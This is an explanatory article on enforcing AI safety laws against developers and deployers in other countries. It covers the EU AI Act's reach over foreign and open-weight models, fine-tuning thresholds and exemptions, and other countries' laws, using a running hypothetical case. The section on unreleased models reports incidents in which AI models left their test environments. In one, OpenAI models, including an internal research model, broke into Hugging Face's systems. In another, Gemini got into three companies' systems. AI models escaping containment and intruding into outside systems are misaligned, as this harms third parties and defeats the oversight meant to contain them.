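# Enforcing AI safety obligations when developer, deployer and harm are in different countries

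## How one AI model comes under several countries' laws

Enforcing AI safety obligations across borders means using one country's laws, regulators and courts against an organisation in another country that has developed, changed or supplied an AI model. Some obligations require a company to test a model before release, document it or report serious incidents. Others are much older, such as the duty not to injure people through carelessness or a defective product. Enforcement is difficult because one company can train a model in one country, a second can sell it as a service from another, and the person harmed may live in a third. Each country has its own rules and officials to apply them.

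Most of the difficulty involves general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. In practice, such a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others let anyone download them, which makes the model an open-weight model, whatever its licence permits.

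### From training to harm

The chain starts with the developer, the organisation that trains the model. A host stores the weights and either offers them for download or runs the model on its own computers and answers requests. Another firm may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. The deployer uses the resulting system in its professional activity, often by building it into a product. A user types a question and gets an output. The victim may be that user or an outsider. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) places a "recipient" at the end of the chain, who is affected by an output but had no part in producing it.

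In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and searched public documents for links between AI organisations, ending up with about 9,700. They treat the supply chain as a network because one firm often holds several positions in it. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other companies and runs its own chatbot. An enforcer therefore has to ask what a firm did with the particular model that caused the harm.

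Even the place where a model is trained can be hard to determine. In *AI and Private International Law*, Svantesson imagines an Italian company whose model and data sit on servers in the United States and Singapore, while staff in India and Nigeria do the work. He suggests that one could look for a centre of gravity, or equally conclude that the training happens in all of those countries at once.

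The user knows best what the output is for, but may not know about flaws that the developer found in testing. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains how these gaps in knowledge affect liability. The law mostly limits liability to harm that the defendant could foresee, and the developer of a general-purpose model can foresee few of its eventual uses. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues do not think limited foresight excuses AI developers, who still control the core components and are few enough to hold great market power.

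They also see a problem in telling each firm's contribution apart. Under product liability law, a component supplier is generally liable for an injury only if its part was defective or it played a substantial role in integrating the part into the product. This rule assumes a court can distinguish the part from the whole. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court has to reconstruct what each firm altered and how the alteration led to the harm, which is slow and expensive.

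Legislators can at least decide in advance who has which duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

### Hosted services and downloadable weights

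How a developer releases a model largely determines what anyone can do about it later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of release options. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. In the middle, people use it through an app, or other companies' software sends it requests through an interface, while the weights stay with the company. Further along, users download the weights and run the model on their own machines, as they can with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1.

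A developer that hosts its model can monitor for abuse, limit a customer's requests, withdraw access, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and points out that the developer loses all of them over a copy someone else has downloaded. A regulator can order the operator of a hosted service to use these controls, and one order can protect all of the service's users because they depend on the same servers.

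The same order does much less when a model's weights are open. The developer can publish a safer version, and the repository (the website that stores the files) can delete the old one, but neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how holders of those copies can modify them, run them on their own hardware and pass them on, all without the developer seeing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. This admission is notable because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, is a Chinese developer that releases open models itself. The framework adds that a fix works only where downstream firms choose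 to install it.

Licence terms do not restore the control a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly put to military use even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. Many people will therefore use them through a company's hosted service. An authority with power over that company can have the service shut down, even though the model's weights stay in circulation.

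### Making rules, trying cases and compelling obedience

Lawyers divide jurisdiction, a state's lawful power to act, into three kinds (Oxman, 2007, *Jurisdiction of States*). Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules, adjudicative jurisdiction is the power to establish whether somebody has broken them and with what consequences, and enforcement jurisdiction is the power to impose those consequences by force, for example by taking property.

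States have broad freedom to regulate people and conduct abroad, which gives their laws extraterritorial reach. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* describes the accepted grounds. A state may regulate what happens on its territory, what its own nationals and companies do elsewhere, and foreign conduct that threatens its security. If someone acts in one country and causes injury in another, the second country can claim jurisdiction on the territorial ground. The EU and the United States also attach conditions to entry into their large markets, and those conditions end up governing how foreign companies work at home. No ground formally outranks the others, so several states can have a valid claim over the same conduct.

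It is unsettled how slight a connection to a country is enough for its law to apply, which matters for open weights because a download page is open to the whole world. Ryngaert doubts that a state can properly apply its criminal law to online material just because people there can view it, if the publisher did not target them, since nobody can know every country's criminal law. Some courts have been less restrained. Oxman recounts that in 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to act against sales of Nazi merchandise on its auction service, although the servers were in the United States and the service was aimed mainly at Americans. US courts generally look for activity aimed at the place where the court sits. This disagreement directly affects developers that post weights for everyone without marketing them to any particular country.

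In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which concerned a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws and their courts' jurisdiction to acts abroad. But it held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another's territory unless a treaty or international custom allows it. German police cannot search an office in Beijing, however clear the breach of German or EU law. A state that wants to enforce its law against a foreign company therefore needs either something within its own borders, such as the company's money, staff or customers, or the other state's help. International lawyers still disagree on whether a state may order an internet company to hand over data that the company stores abroad.

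Britain has so far had the first two powers over 4chan, an American message board, but not the third. The UK's Online Safety Act sets duties for online services, including foreign ones with users in Britain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, decided that 4chan had broken the Act and imposed a fine, which Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* puts at £520,000. 4chan did not pay. It had also sued Ofcom in a US federal court, saying that it has no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad. The court remarked, without ruling on the point, that if so, enforcement would probably have to take place in the United States, where 4chan could seek the protection of American courts.

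The quotation from the court comes from *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* by Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer. His title overstates his evidence, which is that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee only that Ofcom may at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money if foreign courts get in the way. Two weeks earlier, in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) had written that it was "particularly challenging" to recover payments from overseas sites with no UK assets.

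### Regulators and civil courts

Ofcom's action is an example of public enforcement, in which an authority acts on behalf of the state. A regulator applies only its own public law, so the European Commission cannot fine a company for breaking a Chinese safety rule. Courts also rarely apply another state's administrative, criminal or tax law, as Oxman observes. A regulator with an unpaid fine therefore cannot expect a foreign court to apply its statute.

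In private enforcement, an injured person or a party to a contract sues on their own behalf, and the civil court may well apply foreign law. For example, a court in Singapore could hear a claim about an injury in Germany and decide it under German law. Conflict of laws, also called private international law, is the body of rules on which court may hear a cross-border case, which country's law applies and whether the judgment counts abroad. International law leaves these rules mostly to each state. Oxman reports long-standing agreement among most states that when an act in one country injures somebody in another, the country of the injury may use its own law to decide on compensation.

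Winning in court does not guarantee payment. If the defendant's money is abroad, the claimant needs a court there to recognize and enforce the judgment. Svantesson finds that states are clearly more willing to claim jurisdiction than to enforce each other's judgments. Private claimants are still better placed than regulators in one respect, because an ordinary legal procedure exists for seeking enforcement of a civil judgment abroad.

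The division between public and private is not always clear. Some antitrust laws let both the state and private citizens sue, and a civil court that awards punitive damages acts much like a regulator imposing a fine.

### The running case

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese developer with a yearly turnover of €300 million trains a general-purpose model with 4×10^25 operations (single calculations). It publishes the weights on a US-run repository. A Singapore company downloads them, fine-tunes the model with another 2×10^23 operations and sells a service built on the result. A user in Germany follows the service's output and is injured.

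Under the AI Act, a company's obligations depend partly on how much computation it used. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its class for the most capable models (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The Chinese model used four times that many. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant, and the Singapore company added only 0.5% to the original computation. Gomes objects that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computation, so the changes that matter most for safety can escape the rule. Turnover affects the size of a fine.

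The developer is in China, the repository is in the United States, the service is in Singapore, and the injury occurred in Germany, where EU law also applies. At least five parties with different aims might act.

| Who might act | Against whom | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulator | The Chinese developer, and perhaps the Singapore company | Information about the model first; then a change in it, a fine or withdrawal from the EU market |
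| The injured user | The Singapore company, the developer or both | Money, and the evidence to prove the claim |
| The Chinese developer, as licensor | The Singapore company, if it broke the licence | An end to the use, or money |
| An export authority, which decides whether listed technology may leave its country | Whoever sends the weights or the computing hardware abroad | Information about the transfer, and a stop to it |
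| A local authority in Germany | Businesses there that host, sell or use the service | Withdrawal of the service from local users |

Success for one of them may do little for another. Withdrawing the Singapore service would protect future German users but would not compensate the injured one. Damages from the Singapore company would compensate the injured user but would not change the Chinese weights. If the EU regulator persuaded the developer to correct the model, the Singapore company could keep selling the old version until it chose to switch or someone with power over it forced it to.

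## Showing that the EU AI Act reaches a foreign developer or deployer

Before a regulator can demand anything from a company abroad, it has to show that its law applies to that company. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* lists whom the Act binds, and Article 3 defines the terms. A company's home country matters little. An enforcer can take the questions in this order:

1. Is the thing in question a general-purpose AI model, an AI system, or a system with such a model inside it?
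2. Did the company place it on the EU market? If so, Article 2(1)(a) binds the company as provider, wherever it is based.
3. If it is a system that never entered the EU market, does anyone in the EU use its output? If so, Article 2(1)(c) binds its foreign provider and deployer.
4. Does an exemption apply, such as the ones for research and for open-source releases?

Being within the Act's scope imposes few duties by itself. The heaviest duties fall on providers of the most capable models and on firms dealing in "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The provider of an ordinary chatbot mostly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

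### Models and systems

Weights on their own are a model. Recital 97 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) says that a model becomes a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface. One product can therefore contain one company's model inside another company's system, with separate duties for each.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for the first step. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft threshold was 10^22, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, so the final version leaves out more small models. A model's abilities still matter more than its training compute, so a smaller model counts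 as general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad, and one trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech does not.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a foreign company that reads the Act differently may have to defend its interpretation in court.

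The distinction between model and system also determines which authority acts. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. National authorities generally supervise systems, but the AI Office does so when the same company provides both the system and the model in it.

### Placing a model on the EU market

"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Under Article 3, "making available" covers any supply for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The Commission's examples include a web chatbot, a phone app, a cloud service, an API and an upload to a public repository for direct download. In the repository example, the provider is the developer, not the host. A Chinese company that has never sold anything in Europe can therefore become a provider under EU law by uploading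 a model to an American repository.

A developer can contest this by denying that the upload was a commercial activity, which might work for a university laboratory. The European Commission remarks that models trained purely for research by non-commercial groups are unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A company that gives weights away to win customers for its paid services would find that much harder to argue.

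The other objection is that the developer's connection with the EU is too slight, and it is unsettled how much connection is enough. The Commission's example concerns an upload "for direct download on the Union market", which leaves open whether the rule also covers a page that Europeans can merely open. The Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". EU law on product inspections treats goods offered online as available in the EU if the offer targets buyers there. A developer with a page only in Chinese and no European customers could argue by analogy that it targeted nobody in Europe. The analogy is imperfect because a shop can refuse to ship to Germany, whereas an unrestricted download completes the delivery with no further decision by the seller.

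### Why the output rule covers systems and not models

Article 2(1)(c) applies to foreign providers and deployers of AI systems "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". It does not mention models, although Article 2(1)(a) names general-purpose models alongside systems. Model providers' duties also depend on placing a model on the market. A court would have to add words to the Act to bind a developer merely because someone in the EU had read its model's output.

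The rule exists to stop European firms from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad. Suppose a German insurer sends claims to a contractor in India, which runs them through its own AI system and returns the assessments. Nobody has placed the system on the EU market or put it into service there, but the insurer uses the output in Germany, so the Act reaches the contractor.

The Act probably does not reach the company whose model is inside the contractor's system. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the EU market once somebody places a system containing it on that market or puts such a system into service in the EU. Neither has happened here. If the contractor instead sold its software to the insurer, both the system and the model would be on the EU market. The Commission's reading therefore reduces the difference between the Act's reach over models and its reach over systems,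 but does not remove it when the work is done wholly abroad.

Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act where the output "is used" in the EU, but Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there. Suppose a consultant in Brazil uses an AI system to write a report for a Brazilian client, who later forwards it to an office in Paris. The Act then applies to the consultant under the article's wording, but under the recital's wording it applies only if the consultant intended the report to be used in Paris. The recital also does not specify whether the provider's, the deployer's or the client's intention counts.

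The article carries more weight than the recital, because the Court of Justice does not let a recital override the operative text. But read literally, the article would subject a company to EU law because a stranger forwarded a file, which the company could neither foresee nor prevent, so a court might well read the recital's limit into the article. An enforcer is safest with evidence that satisfies both texts, such as German customer accounts, prices in euros or a contract with a European buyer. The Singapore company in the running case sells its service to users in Germany, so it has placed a system on the EU market and a German authority does not need the output rule. The Act treats the company as that system's provider, even though in ordinary speech it only deploys somebody else's model.

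### Firms that modify a model

Fine-tuning could in principle make the Singapore company the provider of the model as well. The Act does not specify when this happens. According to the European Commission, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

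In the running case, the original computation was 4×10^25, so the one-third threshold is about 1.3×10^25. The Singapore company used 2×10^23, or 0.5% of the original computation, and would have needed about 67 times as much to exceed the threshold. So the Chinese developer remains the provider of the model.

If a firm that downloads weights neither knows nor can estimate how much computation went into them, the Commission uses a substitute threshold. This is one third of 10^25 (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The Singapore company is still far below the first threshold, but it would be above the second if it had applied the same fine-tuning to a less capable model of unknown origin.

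The same work can count as a major change to one model and a minor change to another. The Commission explains that training on a given amount of new data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would cover modifications of large models and miss comparable modifications of small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, but expects more to do so as firms spend more on fine-tuning.

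As Gomes noted, someone can strip out safeguards with almost no computation, which is a reason not to treat one third as a fixed boundary. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and the Commission calls its fraction only "indicative". The Commission could argue that a firm which removed a model's refusals to help with weapons had become the provider, even if it used a tiny fraction of the threshold. The firm would reply that the Commission published a number so that companies could rely on it. The guidelines expressly provide for exceptions to the 10^23 figure, but not to the one-third rule.

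A party that becomes a provider by modifying a model has lighter obligations than one that builds a model from scratch. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must assess and reduce its risks.

### A developer that excludes the EU

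A developer can also try to keep its model out of Europe. If a developer first supplies a model to a firm outside the EU, and that firm later sells a system containing it in the EU, the European Commission considers the developer the model's provider. This doesn't apply if the developer has excluded distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' systems. The firm that brings the system to Europe then becomes the model's provider. The law firm Orrick reads the passage the same way in *EU Commission* (2025). Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises US developers that want to stay outside the Act to write such an exclusion into their contracts.

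Suppose the Chinese developer's licence forbids any use in the EU, and the Singapore company ignores it. If the exclusion is effective, the Singapore company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must document how the developer trained the model, summarise training data it has never seen, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The relief for modifiers may not help, since the company owes these duties because it brought the whole model to Europe. In practice, it would need the Chinese developer's help to comply, or would have to withdraw from the EU. The Commission would have a provider that does business with Europeans, but no claim on the Chinese developer, the only company that can explain the model.

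It is doubtful that a licence excluding EU use is enough by itself to keep an open-weight model off the EU market. The exception concerns models first supplied outside the EU, and a public repository supplies them everywhere at once. If anyone in Berlin can download the files, the Commission could cite its repository example and argue that the model was on the EU market from the first day. The developer would answer that "making available" means supply for use in the EU, which its licence expressly forbids. The guidelines do not resolve this. The developer's position would be much stronger if it blocked downloads from European addresses, and very weak if it continued to serve European customers. Whether the developer can enforce such a clause against the Singapore company is a separate question of contract and copyright.

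### The open-source exemption

A model is not exempt from the Act just because its weights are open. Providers of free and open-source models are excused from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to firms that build on the model, and appointing an authorised representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

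Many licences advertised as open do not qualify. According to the European Commission, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the author or share modified versions on similar terms. It may also contain proportionate safety restrictions, for example on uses that pose a significant risk to public security. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. A clause excluding the EU would presumably also disqualify a licence, because it bars a whole region from using the model and is not a safety restriction.

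The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and it must not charge for the model. The Commission defines charging broadly, to include requiring a support contract, offering the model only on a website that shows advertisements, and collecting users' personal data for anything beyond security. Optional paid extras do not count, so a provider can sell a premium version alongside the free one.

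None of the three exemptions applies if the model has systemic risk. The Chinese developer's model is above the threshold for presuming such risk, so its licence does not exempt the developer. The developer should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold, which may have been before training ended. It also needed to appoint a representative before publishing the weights. Article 54 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office address that representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

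For an enforcer, the requirement to appoint a representative may be the most useful of these, because it gives the AI Office someone in the EU to contact. The exemption removes that contact for the foreign developers that are otherwise hardest to find, which are those that publish weights, sell nothing in Europe and stay below the threshold.

The developer could still try to regain the exemption by arguing that its model, despite passing the threshold, lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. This is a serious argument because the European Commission accepts that this level rises over time, and a model trained with 4×10^25 operations may be well behind the leaders by the time its developer publishes it. However, the developer has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't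 help the developer's case, since the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk and not as proof of its absence.

### Models that nobody has released

Everything so far assumes that a model has left the developer's premises in some form. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the best-known repository for open models. According to OpenAI's technical report, as recounted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab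 incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats as a first test of the Act's limits.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applied to a model that its developer had never offered to anyone, though nobody disputes that outsiders were harmed.

The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models starts from its definitions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, combines three of them. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release. A provider is somebody who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means supplying it to others. A model that stays in a laboratory seems to fall outside all three. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific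 research and development. In Soares's article, Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says more generally that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

The argument that the Act covers an unreleased model depends on how the company uses it. Following Recital 97, the European Commission counts a model used only internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to what the company supplies to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Weil therefore advises that purely internal use is generally outside the Act only if neither condition holds. AI companies say that their models now do much of the work of developing the next ones. If so, a company could struggle to argue that an internal model that writes the code for its commercial products is not essential to them.

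Some months before the intrusion, Pistillo (2025) examined this dispute in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. He sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal deployment within the Act, then tests them against the research exemptions. The wording of those exemptions gives an enforcer some room to argue that they don't apply. Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the *sole* purpose, which is hard to claim for a model that also helps with commercial work. Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an intrusion into a live company that began as a test meant to stay inside the laboratory.

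The Commission makes a broader argument. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The duty to notify before training is finished supports this. Both points are stronger for a model the company releases or plans to release than for one it never intends to release, because the duties fall on providers and in the latter case the company may not be one.

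The AI Office can avoid much of this if an internal research model shares its pre-training with a product already on sale in Europe. The European Commission regards everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release, so the provider's duties extend to the internal model without any argument about internal use. The AI Office would need to know how the company built the model, which is one reason to ask for its records. A company that started a fresh training run for purely experimental purposes would be in the best position to resist.

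Gori thinks that experts have yet to agree on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release, but Andrš warns companies not to assume that what stays in-house is out of scope. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable under the Act but doubts that every future incident will be. The Commission is already acting on the view that the Act can apply to in-house models. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report on an earlier incident in May, when models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

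The question is more pressing for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a regulator that has to wait until the weights are released can no longer prevent anyone from copying them. The duties that could make a difference, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, have to apply before release.

### Arranging a business to stay outside the Act

A company that understands these rules can plan around some of them. Besides excluding the EU by contract, it can do the following.

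A foreign developer can keep a published model below the systemic-risk threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The European Commission's total for the smaller model excludes the computation used to train the larger one, but includes the computation used to generate the outputs, unless they are publicly accessible. A developer could therefore keep a very large model in-house, publish a distilled version under an open licence and need no representative in the EU. The Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk on grounds other than its training computation.

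A developer can also avoid being the provider by letting another company publish the model. If a company commissions a model from a laboratory and releases it under its own name, the Commission treats that company, not the laboratory, as the provider. This makes sense when the company is a genuine customer, but a laboratory could also use the rule to place the obligations on a small affiliate with few assets. A court might disregard an arrangement that had no other purpose. Moving only the fine-tuning to an affiliate is less effective, because a firm counts as a separate modifier only if it is independent of the original provider and not acting on its behalf. Anything an affiliate does on the developer's instructions is treated as part of the developer's own model.

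Keeping an AI system abroad and sending only its results to European clients does little to shield the company running it from the Act, because the output rule was written for that situation. The arrangement gives more protection to the company's model supplier.

### When the duties apply

Timing, like scope, can decide a case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Its recitals cite late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of those rules would have started to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and the amended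 articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines; most other rules not listed below |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
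| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates |

The August 2027 deadline for older models also covers later versions built from the same pre-training run, because the European Commission treats them as the same model. A provider that kept improving a model first released in early 2025 could therefore claim the later date for a much more capable version, but not for a model from a new pre-training run.

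If the Chinese developer first published its weights after 2 August 2025, the Commission can enforce the developer's duties now. Even if the Singapore company's service counts as a stand-alone high-risk system, the rules on matters such as risk management and human oversight will not apply to it until December 2027. If the service is on the market before then, those rules will apply only if the company significantly changes its design afterwards. Until December 2027, the main parts of the Act that a German authority can use against the company are the bans and the transparency rules, which may have little to do with the injury.

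## Using other countries' AI safety laws, and what to do when they conflict

South Korea, California, New York and China, like the EU, have AI laws that can apply to foreign developers. A German authority cannot enforce the non-EU laws itself, but it can alert a regulator that can, and it can read any safety documents they require the developer to publish.

### What each law covers and requires

The table shows these laws as they stand in December 2026. The California entries follow the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York entries follow the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both states define a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

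| Law | What connects a foreign company to it | Main safety duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Its AI affects users or the market in Korea | From 10^26 operations: manage risks, protect users and report to the ministry. Separate duties for "high-impact" uses. Some foreign companies must appoint a representative | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
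| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The text names no link to California | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days. With revenue above $500 million: also publish and follow a safety framework | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation, only for developers above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. With revenue above $500 million: also file a statement of owners and contacts | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, only for developers above $500 million; $1,000 a day for not filing the statement |
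| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | It offers a service to the public in mainland China | Keep banned content out of outputs and correct the model if it appears; security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Set by other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law; blocking of foreign services |
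| China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026 | It runs a network in mainland China, or endangers China's cybersecurity from abroad | Secure the network; stop banned information from spreading | Cyberspace Administration, police and other authorities | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million); foreign offenders' assets can also be frozen |

South Korea's law has the widest stated reach and the smallest fine. FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* quotes the law as covering "acts conducted abroad that affect the domestic market or users". Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* separates transparency rules, safety rules for frontier models and broader obligations for high-impact AI. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists medical devices, hiring and loan decisions among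 the high-impact uses. For the largest models, Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes risk management and user protection throughout a system's life, with reports to the ministry.

A company can often avoid even the small fine. A company that breaks the high-impact rules is fined only if it then ignores a corrective order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The ministry also announced in September 2025 that it would defer fines for at least a year (Asia Business Daily, *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*), so a fine before late January 2027 is unlikely.

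The duty to appoint a Korean representative may be more useful to an enforcer. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, it can apply to a foreign company with no office in Korea if the company passes any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The law treats the representative's violations as the company's own, according to Chambers. These thresholds suit hosted services better than open weights, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it, and nobody counts the people in Korea who run downloaded copies.

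California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are similar because New York replaced much of its original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Both laws target catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report an injury to one person only in narrow circumstances, for example if they have lost control of the model. Every frontier developer must publish a report on its model and report incidents, but SB 53 imposes no civil penalty on those with less than $500 million in revenue if they fail to do so.

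Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for firms that modify a model. A frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 computing operations, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably does not count as one.

New York's law could grow stricter, since the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The word "operating" in the law's territorial clause matters for open weights, because a frontier model that a New York firm downloads and runs is operating in New York, even though the developer had no part in the firm's decision and cannot reverse it.

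China's Interim Measures protect the public in mainland China, so they don't cover models that a company offers only abroad. If a foreign service breaks them, the Cyberspace Administration can ask other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. The Cybersecurity Law's old clause on foreign offenders concerned attacks on critical infrastructure, but the amended clause covers anyone abroad who endangers China's cybersecurity. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, note this longer reach and also credit the amendment with "dedicated AI compliance provisions". However, the new article on AI gives companies no specific duty and instead commits the state to supporting research and monitoring risks.

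In the running case, the Chinese model's 4×10^25 operations are 40% of the frontier threshold in California, New York and South Korea, and the Singapore company's fine-tuning barely changes the total. Of these jurisdictions, only the EU would place the model in its most demanding class. South Korea could ask the developer to appoint a representative if Koreans use the model and the developer earns enough from AI, but refusing would cost the developer at most about $20,000. China's rules apply to any service the developer offers to the Chinese public, but they don't cover an injury in Germany.

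### How far American law can reach abroad

US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. If Congress has not, the court identifies the conduct the statute mainly concerns and asks whether that conduct took place in the United States. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to let Australian investors use US securities fraud law over shares they had bought in Australia.

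Whether a federal AI safety law applied to foreign developers would therefore depend heavily on its wording. A duty to test models during training, with no mention of foreign developers, probably would not bind a company that trains in Hangzhou, even if Americans suffered the harm. A duty attached to offering a model to American users would bind that company, because the offer happens in the United States. Congress can also explicitly override the presumption that federal laws apply only within the country, as it did in the Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers foreign business practices likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States.

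California's courts apply a similar presumption to the state's own statutes. SB 53 does not say that a developer must have a link to California, but a court would probably infer that requirement rather than apply the law to every frontier developer in the world.

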